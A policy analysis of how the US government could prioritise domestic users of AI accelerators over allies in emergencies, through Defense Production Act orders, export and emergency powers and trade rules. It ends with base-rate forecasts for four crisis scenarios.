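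Suppose that, during a wave of cyberattacks, an American cyber-defence agency wants 30,000 accelerators for two weeks to search hospital software for flaws. It sends a rated order to a cloud company in Virginia that has 100,000. The order states that it is rated, gives its rating level, the programme it supports and a delivery date, and carries an official's signature. The company must accept it unless one of a few exceptions applies, and in an emergency the agency can demand an answer within six hours.

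The company first uses its 5,000 idle accelerators. It can't take the 10,000 that already serve rated Pentagon contracts, so the other 25,000 it needs have to come from unrated customers. The rating puts the agency ahead of all the unrated customers but doesn't rank those customers against each other, so the company can choose which of them wait.

| Customer | Before | If all unrated customers lose the same share | If the training run gives way first | If foreigners give way first |
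|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, already rated | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI developer's training run | 50,000 | 35,300 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| American businesses | 25,000 | 17,600 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Danish hospitals and banks | 10,000 | 7,100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Cyber-defence agency | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The Act protects the company from liability if a rated order makes it fail another customer. A Danish court might not accept that defence, so the company has some reason to let down American customers first, but its largest American customers probably matter more to it. Refusing the order could bring a fine of $10,000, which Congress set in 1950 and which is trivial for a cloud company. Executives who wilfully refuse can also go to prison for up to a year.

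The US government might never find out which customers had waited. Officials told GAO that agencies can't see whether a company had to move unrated orders to fill a rated one. A Danish hospital would notice only slower service, and the US government could truthfully say it had restricted no exports.

### Allocation orders and the limits of compulsion

If ratings don't free enough capacity, the president can issue an allocation order. It can require companies to reserve capacity, divert it to a new purpose or limit how much goes to a particular use. An order limiting training runs could even help allies by freeing accelerators for other users.

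GAO found only one allocation order in the same seven years, the April 2020 ban on mask exports, which was also meant to stop hoarding. The ban exempted Canada and Mexico, as well as the regular foreign customers of any manufacturer that had sold at least 80% of its output at home. A similar exemption for compute would protect an ally that had rented steadily for years, but not one that first asked for capacity during the crisis.

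According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. AI accelerators would probably qualify. Dodge (2024) argued in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the shortage at the time already justified giving the government priority access to them, but conceded that this could displace important private users.

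Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can also make a company provide something new. The question became urgent in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein considers the government's power to demand priority access to an existing product well established. A demand for the same model without Anthropic's usage restrictions is harder to classify. The government could argue that it wants the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the product. An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend.

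James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, found that some agencies think they can compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily make, but he objects that the Act doesn't clearly grant that power. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him. They let a company refuse a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

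This dispute gives an ally little protection, since cloud companies already rent out accelerators. It would matter more if the government ordered a company to build a system for sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic did not have in June. Even then, Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may make a company comply without a court deciding the question.

The Act may also lapse soon. A stopgap funding law moved its expiry to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the law in early September. Taxpayers for Common Sense lists two earlier lapses, in late 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991. The 1990–91 lapse covered the entire Gulf War, when the government used older laws to keep its priority on military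 orders. Another lapse would therefore limit a civilian cyber-defence agency more than the Pentagon.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow the use of Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The new condition would do little for allies, because a president facing mass cyberattacks would declare an emergency anyway.

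### Can an ally get a rating?

An ally can get a rated order if American officials agree. The Act defines national defence to include military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so compute for a Danish power grid could qualify.

Foreign governments usually seek priority for their defence orders through a security-of-supply arrangement between their defence ministry and the Pentagon. Each side agrees to try to get priority for the other's orders. The Pentagon does this by approving a priority rating, while most partners rely on companies that have volunteered to put American orders first. India became the eighteenth partner in August 2024. The others included Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. France, Germany and Taiwan were not partners. A foreign government that needs help with civilian infrastructure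 can apply through the Department of Homeland Security instead.

Officials designed these arrangements for goods such as aircraft parts, but ratings can also cover services, so accelerators rented by a defence ministry could probably qualify. No ally is known to have tried this. The arrangements are not legally binding, and Washington can refuse any request.

A rating would still be worth having. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the company must first fill the one with the earlier delivery date, whichever country it comes from. A Danish order due on Thursday would be filled before an American order with the same rating due on Saturday. Washington could get around this by giving its own order the higher of the two rating levels, but an official would have to decide to do so. Denmark would be much better off getting the rating before a crisis than applying for it during one.

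Congress has gone further for Australia, Britain and Canada by letting their companies count as domestic sources under Title III of the Act. Title III covers subsidies and loans, so it could help pay for a data centre in Canada but wouldn't give a Canadian customer priority over others. Only five of at least 182 companies that received Title III investments from 2018 to 2024 were outside the United States, all in Canada.

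### Export licences and emergency economic powers

The government would need a different tool to make foreigners give up compute first. An export licence requirement is the fastest, because the Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by letter.

The legal basis for US export controls is poorly suited to a shortage. The 1979 export control law allowed restrictions to prevent an excessive drain of scarce materials, but the 2018 law that replaced it allows them for national security and foreign policy reasons instead. Officials can still describe a shortage as a security problem, and in January 2026 they added a test of American supply to the licensing rule for chip sales to China. The 2018 law also shields most licensing decisions from court review. Officials might therefore tell an ally that they were worried about diversion when they actually wanted to keep the chips at home,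 and offering inspections would not then help the ally get them.

Licences are also a poor fit for rented compute. A Danish bank that runs its own software on accelerators in Virginia isn't receiving a chip, and the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to customers based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. To cut the bank off, a president might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, such as the bank's contract.

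The Supreme Court decided in February 2026 that this law doesn't authorise tariffs, but it left the power to block transactions in place. A company might still be able to contest a block in court, because the law exempts information and informational materials. That exemption might cover a model's answers, but it would be harder to apply to computing time. The law allows confiscation only when the United States is at war or under attack, and then only from those responsible, so it would not let a president take chips that an ally owned.

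### What allied governments could do

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 gives it emergency powers over chips. If the Council of the EU declares a crisis, the European Commission can order some chip factories to put essential products first, mainly factories that have accepted this duty in return for public support or special status. A company that refuses faces penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover. These powers would free very little compute, because Europe makes almost no accelerators and the Act doesn't cover cloud capacity. The Commission adopted its proposal for a successor, Chips Act 2.0, shortly before 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

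The other supplier states have more leverage through what they export, and most of them can restrict exports because of a shortage alone.

| Government | Main input | Security powers | Shortage powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | National licences under EU export rules | Only through the EU, which used them for masks and vaccines |
| Japan | Wafers and chemicals | Foreign exchange and trade law | Approval rules on economic grounds, under the same law |
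| South Korea | Memory | Foreign trade law | Emergency orders under its price stabilisation law, used for masks in 2020 |
| Taiwan | Chip fabrication | Foreign trade law | The same law, in a serious shortage |

Taiwan has shown that a government can use such powers and retreat quickly. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended the limits two days later. Similar limits would put pressure on the United States as slowly as South Korean limits on memory chips would.

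A host state could act faster by taking over a data centre on its own soil. British ministers can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and France used similar powers to requisition masks. The host would probably have to pay compensation, but that would be unlikely to stop it in an emergency.

The practical obstacles are more serious. Cloud companies run their data centres largely through software controlled from elsewhere. Officials who took over an American-owned site could have thousands of working accelerators but lack the passwords, encryption keys or scheduling software to use them. Local engineers could install their own software, but that would take time, and Washington could stop the next delivery of chips. Requisition would work better where a local firm already ran the machines.

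### Why trade law is too slow

World trade rules ban most export prohibitions and quotas on goods, including chips. The rules have several exceptions besides the critical-shortage clause that the Australia–Singapore protocol builds on. One covers goods in short supply, provided that all members remain entitled to an "equitable share of the international supply". Another lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security during a war or other international emergency.

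The short-supply exception is the most useful to an ally because it supports a claim to part of the supply. But Washington would probably rely on the security exception, and it maintains that no outside judge can review its security decisions. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, ruling in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that it could check whether an emergency existed. A war over Taiwan or a wave of state-backed cyberattacks would very likely qualify as an emergency.

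Even a strong WTO case would be decided too late to help in a crisis. The complaining country must normally allow 60 days for talks before it can ask for a panel. A case over China's restrictions on raw materials began in June 2009 and ended in January 2012. Since then, the WTO's appeals body has lost all its judges, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The WTO also does not award damages for past harm, so a government could restrict exports for six months, lift the restriction and owe nothing.

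Rented compute, the kind an ally can lose most quickly, has the weakest legal protection. It counts as a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no general ban on export restrictions like the one for goods.

### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the most prominent promise the United States has made its partners about compute. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* lists seven countries that signed at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. ITIF's list is more plausible, since the higher counts seem to include governments that only attended or signed later.

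Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026. Nine had joined in one week in June, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Neither Denmark nor Canada is on the list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), although the EU's signature gives Denmark an indirect link. Taiwan takes part without having signed, and has a separate joint statement with the United States from January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

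The full declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains no guarantee of supply. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "support" and "seek". The closest they come to promising access is saying they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They don't define "trusted partners", so a country could sign and still not be one. The text doesn't mention shortages or emergencies, and it sets no quantities, deadlines or duty to warn partners before restricting exports. The protocol between Australia and Singapore also commits them only to endeavour, but it does require notice and consultation.

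The Atlantic Council describes a "concierge" service that helps partner governments buy American AI products. This could be useful in an ordinary year, but helping an ally place an order is not a promise to let the order leave the country during a crisis.

Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and to protect them from theft and hostile control. They also stressed mutually beneficial access to new technology and proposed five working groups, one of them on supply chain cooperation. That group could discuss how to divide compute in a shortage, but none of the reported commitments covers this. Singapore was one of the ten signatories, and four days later Washington imposed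 its new licence requirement on chips bound for the country.

### Proposals for firmer commitments

The most ambitious idea is a joint allied AI project, which supporters often compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Allies would contribute money, electricity, memory chips and chipmaking machines, and in return receive a fixed right to use the resulting models and the computers that run them. Each member would then have something to lose if the project broke up.

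The main objection is that the strongest partner could leave once it no longer needed the others. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to develop the atomic bomb together, and in 1944 their leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. An agreement on AI would at least need to be public and approved by Congress.

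A less demanding option is to pool capacity. Suppose ten countries each have 1,000 accelerators and promise 10% of them to any member under attack. If one country is attacked, it gets 900 more and nearly doubles its capacity. If five are attacked, the other five release 500, or 100 for each country attacked. If all ten are attacked, nobody gets anything. The main objection to pooling is that it works worst in a crisis that hits everyone at once. American membership would help a great deal, since 2% of American compute would add at least 30% to what the EU has, but the United States would have the least to gain of any member.

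Governments and companies have pooled computers in an emergency before. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and others set up a consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers free time on supercomputers, and British, Japanese, South Korean and Swiss institutions joined it. The consortium matched over a hundred projects with machines. But it relied on volunteers, and most of the machines were research computers whose owners could delay other work without failing paying customers.

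Allies could also insist on having more compute on their own territory. A Danish data centre would keep running if the United States stopped exports, and Danish officials could physically reach it. The main objection is that location doesn't guarantee control, since an American owner must still obey American orders and a Danish one still needs new chips every few years. A host government could reduce the risk from an American owner by requiring local operators and a contract that lets them take over if the owner cuts off service.

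Chip designers could make usage terms enforceable by adding a secure component that reports roughly where a chip is, or that slows the chip unless someone renews a digital licence every few months. A supplier that feared diversion to China could then sell to Malaysia or Singapore with more confidence. This would weaken the case for denying chips on security grounds but would not help in a shortage.

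Whoever issues the licences could switch off chips that an ally already owns, which could even make allies less safe. Nvidia has argued against building in such a switch, partly because hackers might learn to use it. Designers could require digital signatures from both governments before anyone could change a chip's terms, so that neither government could disable the chip alone. The ally would still have to trust that the designer had left no hidden way around the second signature. And if licences expired by default, Washington could disable the chips by not signing.

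The easiest firm commitment to make would use an existing law. Washington could approve priority ratings in advance for a fixed amount of each ally's emergency compute, for example 60% of what its hospitals and power companies normally rent. In a crisis, American cloud companies would be legally required to serve those customers before any American customer without a rating. The main objection is that a president could still cancel the ratings or give other customers a higher one. But that would require a signed order, and the ally would know immediately that Washington had broken its promise.

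## From the record to a forecast

The law gives a president several ways to put American users of AI compute first. Whether a president would use them against allies is harder to predict and depends largely on which past shortage compute most resembles.

### How compute differs from earlier goods

**Reuse.** A vaccine dose can be used only once, but an accelerator can serve a Danish hospital on Monday and an American one on Tuesday. This makes sharing more likely, because a lender can take its chips back almost at once. Nobody can store unused computing time either, so there is little point in keeping chips idle unless their owner will need them soon. But a hospital can't plan its defences around a loan that may end at any moment.

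**Remote control** makes withholding more likely. French officials had to seize Mölnlycke's masks from a warehouse in Lyon, and Sweden could demand them back. A cloud company can disconnect a foreign customer without leaving its own offices or seizing any goods that another government could demand back. A government also risks less by cutting off something it can restore, so compute cutoffs will probably be more frequent and shorter than mask seizures.

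Mask output caught up with demand within months, but data centres take years to build. A government that gives up computing capacity in the first week of a crisis can't expect a surplus within eight weeks, so it has more reason to hoard.

**Private owners.** Cloud companies want to keep their foreign customers, which favours sharing in normal times but protects those customers less in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. If the US government took over that capacity and paid the market price, the owner would lose some goodwill abroad but very little money.

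**The military value of compute** gives a government reasons to refuse rivals and anyone who might pass chips on to them. It can also give it a reason to share with close allies, because an attacker can use an undefended Danish network, for example, to reach American ones. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). But the coronavirus also crossed borders, and most governments still served their own people first.

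**Allied chokepoints.** Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese suppliers could retaliate, which makes Washington more likely to share new chips. Their pressure works slowly, so it protects rented capacity much less. It may also weaken over time. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to reproduce it at home.

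### How Europe reacted to its dependence on GPS

The United States runs the GPS satellite navigation system, and for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Europe came to depend on GPS anyway. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites an estimate that 6–7% of Europe's GDP relied on satellite navigation.

In 1998 European officials asked for a share in running GPS. The US refused, mainly for military reasons, according to the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999). If Europe accepted GPS as the world standard, the US would consider stating that it intended to keep the signal free and available, and agreeing to give notice before any planned withdrawal. The Commission did not think relying on GPS gave Europe enough assurance, so it proposed a separate European system, Galileo, at an estimated cost of €2.2–2.9 billion.

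The United States then removed much of the original grievance. It stopped degrading the GPS signal in May 2000 and decided in 2007 to buy new satellites without the ability to do so, according to the US government's page *Selective Availability*. SpaceNews reported that American officials had "gone hoarse over the years" reassuring Europeans. Europe still built Galileo. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* reports that the system began operating in 2016, eight years behind the original plan. The EU set aside about €7.1 billion for 2014–2020 alone for Galileo and EGNOS, a system that corrects satellite signals, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018).

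Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a capability, even its friends build their own, because they never fully believe its assurances. They expect the problem to be worse for AI, because private firms own the capability and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. But Europe also had a commercial motive, since the Commission wanted European companies to have a share of a market that it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

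GPS is more like an AI model than like compute, because one more user doesn't leave less for the others. The United States never had to choose between serving American drivers and Danish ones. Galileo is therefore good evidence of how allies react to dependence, but not of how a supplier behaves in a shortage.

One warning about suppliers comes from GPS. Washington stopped degrading the signal worldwide, which had hurt everyone, but the US government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on GPS says that the military was developing ways to deny the signal in particular regions instead. The equivalent for AI would be an order like that of June 2026 that spared American users.

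### What others predict

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an early forecast, Frazier (2025) expected countries to stop relying on allies for chips, data and energy and to move gradually towards full domestic control. Many governments now say they want that control, but few are getting closer to it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually American. Most countries seem to be negotiating the terms of their dependence instead of ending it.

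An article in Chicago Policy Review predicts that those terms will differ between allies. Washington would keep the most capable systems at home and let partners use versions that are delayed, monitored or weaker. The article compares this to exports of fighter aircraft, except that an aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, while a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time. It names Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states as the most likely to negotiate better versions. The trusted-partner exemption of June 2026 fits this prediction, but the government dropped the whole system four days later.

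Woodward and Rogoyski think Washington will use such orders again. Governments tend to reuse tools they have shown to work, and other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. They also expect the US to attach conditions to access, such as limits on cooperation with China. They admit they are generalising from a single episode. Their case is convincing for dangerous models, but an order about security is weak evidence of what Washington would do if it were short of chips.

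The Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is more hopeful about American interests. The United States is running into limits on electricity and public tolerance for data centres, while its allies have land, power and capital. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore argue that Washington should lead a loose coalition that builds compute together. They suggest that countries hosting the compute could gain influence like that of oil exporters, because taking even a single-digit percentage of world supply offline would do real harm.

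This is a good argument for building abroad over the next decade, but it doesn't establish who would get the capacity during an emergency. A host that switched off a data centre would hurt its own users first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves warn that foreign providers might cut access in a crisis, or exporters might redirect limited capacity to other priorities.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could make cooperation easier. They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and Covid-19, and find that countries cooperated best when four conditions held:

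- The harm fell on all the major powers alike.
- Institutions for responding already existed.
- People agreed about the cause.
- A few bodies had the authority to act quickly.

Covid-19 did not meet most of these criteria. The paper suggests drafting agreements in advance, as American officials did with an amendment on refrigerant gases years before governments adopted it in 2016.

The first condition, harm to everyone, works against sharing compute. In 2008 it encouraged cooperation partly because central banks could create more money, so helping a foreign bank didn't leave a domestic one short. Nobody can expand the supply of accelerators in a week, so the more evenly a cyber emergency hits every country, the more their governments will compete for the same chips.

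The paper is mainly about rules and joint responses, where its argument works better. Governments can share a warning, a software fix or a safety test without giving anything up. An American agency that refused to lend Denmark 1,000 accelerators might still use them to search the same hospital software for flaws and send Denmark the fixes.

### A worked forecast for a wave of cyberattacks

The event to forecast is that, within 60 days of a severe wave of cyberattacks on the United States and many of its allies, the U.S. government takes a legal step that puts American users of compute ahead of foreign ones. Rated orders count if officials place them for the emergency, rather than as part of the Pentagon's routine purchasing, and they displace foreign customers.

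The first step is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. The medical shortage of 2020 is a reasonable choice, because a running data centre resembles a warehouse full of masks. Four of the five main states that supply AI chips restricted medical exports that year, and Japan did not. That is 80%, but five cases is a very small sample. A common correction is to add two imaginary cases, one state that restricted exports and one that did not, which gives five out of seven, or 71%, equivalent to odds of 2.5 to 1.

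The next step is to adjust the odds for differences between the cases and the event:

1. The 2020 count includes every kind of restriction, while the event requires a formal one. Washington could instead telephone a few cloud companies. Halving the odds gives 1.25 to 1.
2. The United States has plenty of compute at home and could pause AI developers' training runs before touching foreign customers. Multiplying by 0.7 gives about 0.88 to 1.
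3. New capacity can't arrive within 60 days, and agencies already place rated orders routinely. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 1.3 to 1, or 57%.

The multipliers are guesses. If the first were a quarter instead of a half, the answer would be 40%, and without it the answer would be 72%. Changing the reference class makes a much bigger difference.

| Reference class | Cases with restrictions | Base rate after correction | After the same adjustments |
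|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI supplier states, medical goods, 2020 | 4 of 5 | 71% | 57% |
| All governments, medical goods, 2020 | 91 of about 195 | 47% | 32% |
| Governments that acted early in the Hormuz crisis, 2026 | 17 of 77 | 23% | 13% |
| Five AI supplier states, chips, 2021 | none known of 5 | 14% | 8% |

If the adjustments captured every difference, each row would end at the same number. Someone who started from the chip shortage should adjust upwards, because a government can use a running data centre far more easily than a half-made wafer. But there is no evidence of how large that adjustment should be.

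One way to weight the classes is to give the first row 70% and the last row 30%, which produces about 42%. The multipliers and weights are rough, so 30–60% is a fair range.

### Forecasts for four crises

The table treats the eighteen countries listed in the AI Diffusion framework as close US allies. It assumes that the US government keeps roughly its present legal powers and share of the world's compute.

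| | Taiwan shock | Mass cyberattack | Race for a decisive capability | Dangerous model incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the scarce input | American chip designers and the US government, with Korea for memory | Five American cloud companies, under US law | US and Chinese governments and a few developers | The developer and its home government |
| Likely first move | Washington reserves finished chips for defence orders | Washington asks for capacity informally, then places rated orders | Washington moves compute to a few projects and restricts the newest models | An order to withdraw or license the model |
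| Close allies | Those needed to rebuild production get chips, others wait | Slower or smaller service, with help from shared software fixes | A role for those that contribute something, older models for the rest | Lose access, then regain it early |
| Other partners | Wait longest | Lose capacity first | Shut out of the newest systems | Regain access later |
| Duration | A year or more | Weeks, with repeats | Open-ended | Weeks, or months after serious harm |
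| Scope for retaliation | Large but slow | Small | Moderate but slow | Small, and allies may agree with the order |

Besides formal domestic priority, two events matter to an ally. A cut in existing access occurs when a government's action deprives users in at least one close ally of a tenth of their rented compute, or of a leading model they use, for a week or more. A breach occurs when a supplier state, or a firm acting on its orders, fails to deliver what a signed contract or agreement promised a user in a close ally. Withdrawing a service is not a breach if the contract allows it.

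The ranges below are the author's judgement of how likely each event would be within 60 days of a crisis starting. They do not estimate how likely the crises themselves are.

| Crisis | Formal domestic priority | Cut in existing allied access | Breach of a written commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan shock | 40–70% | 10–25% | 35–60% |
| Mass cyberattack | 30–60% | 25–50% | 15–40% |
| Race for a decisive capability | 25–55% | 35–65% | 20–45% |
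| Dangerous model incident | 5–15% | 50–80% | 10–25% |

After a Taiwan shock, buyers would fight over chips that had been ordered but not delivered. Even chips made in Arizona might be stuck, because nearly all advanced packaging for AI happens in Taiwan. The Pentagon would want the finished chips, and Nvidia would then miss firm delivery dates for some foreign customers. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have the best prospects of getting their chips, because Washington couldn't rebuild production without them. A war or blockade would justify an estimate at the top of the first range, and an earthquake would justify one at the bottom.

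In a cyber emergency, the US government could use idle chips and those running training jobs before it needed an ally's share, so a cut to that share is less likely than formal priority. The response to WannaCry also gives some hope, because companies and officials shared information informally and well. But a researcher stopped that attack by buying a domain name, which didn't use up anything others needed.

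The race is the hardest case to forecast because no past shortage closely matches it. Formal priority gets a lower range than a cut because a government that wanted secrecy might not publish an order. Allies with something to contribute could bargain for a place, as the Emirates did over chips. Allies that were shut out would have few good alternatives. Chicago Policy Review argues that if Europe turned to China, it would replace its dependence on the United States with a deeper one that would be harder to contest.

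Shortage would hardly matter after a dangerous incident. The June 2026 order is the only clear precedent for a cut, and no similar order is known to have followed OpenAI's containment failure a month later. One order in two cases is a very weak base rate, but the forecast range assumes an incident that did serious harm. Breaches of contract are much less likely than cuts, because few users have a contract that promises access even if a government orders a cut. Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions are also easiest to meet in this crisis, because government AI security institutes already test models and allies would have little reason to want a dangerous model back.

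### What should change these estimates

| Estimate | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Formal domestic priority | Washington extends its January 2026 test of American supply to sales outside China, or agencies use rated orders for cloud capacity in a small incident | The Defense Production Act lapses, or cloud companies agree in advance to reserve capacity for the government |
| Cut in existing access | Cloud and AI companies start sorting users by nationality, or another order makes no exception for allies | Washington publishes criteria for restrictions and exempts allies, or approves priority ratings for their hospitals |
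| Breach of a commitment | Allies sign contracts for large emergency amounts that the US government hasn't endorsed | Contracts promise smaller amounts, and Washington signs them too |
| All three, Taiwan shock | Chinese forces begin inspecting ships bound for Taiwan, or the Pentagon starts stockpiling accelerators | New packaging plants open outside Taiwan |
| All three, cyberattack | Rental prices for accelerators jump, or American hospitals are among the first victims | Defenders can do the work with smaller models on local chips |
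| All three, race | Washington takes direct control of a developer or classifies its work | Allies hold a contractual share of a joint project |
| All three, model incident | The model has already helped someone attack American targets | American and allied institutes test the model together and agree on a fix |

Some signs raise one estimate and lower another. If Denmark signed a contract for guaranteed emergency capacity, a cut would become less likely but a breach would become more likely, because there would then be a promise to break.

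The first test may come soon, because the Defense Production Act is close to expiring. A long lapse should lower the estimate of formal priority in a cyber emergency by perhaps ten points. It should lower the Taiwan estimate by less, because a lapse would limit the Pentagon less.

### Are there enough cases to forecast from?

A sceptic could reject all twelve ranges. Four of the five governments imposed restrictions, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99% even if their decisions were independent, and they weren't, because all five faced the same virus in the same weeks. Choosing the chip shortage as the reference class lowers the estimate from 57% to 8%, and whoever picks the class can get almost any result in between. The outcome also depends mainly on one government, and perhaps on a handful of people in it, whose decision can't be predicted by counting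 what Taiwan or South Korea did with masks.

This objection is largely right, so 42% should not be treated as meaningfully different from 50%. But a dependent state still has to decide whether to pay for a backup, and a rough number may be enough for that. Suppose Denmark puts the chance of a severe cyber crisis at 5% a year and expects to lose $5 billion if its access is cut during one. Suppose also that it could spend $100 million on domestic computing capacity that would last four years and prevent half that loss. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such capacity, for a government's most sensitive work, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

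If a cut were certain in every crisis, the backup would save an average of $125 million a year, or $500 million over its life. It pays for itself if the chance of a cut is above 20%. The whole range of 25–50% exceeds that, so Denmark should buy the backup without waiting for a better estimate. An official who thinks the 2021 chip shortage is the better precedent would put the chance well below 20% and could reasonably decide not to buy it.
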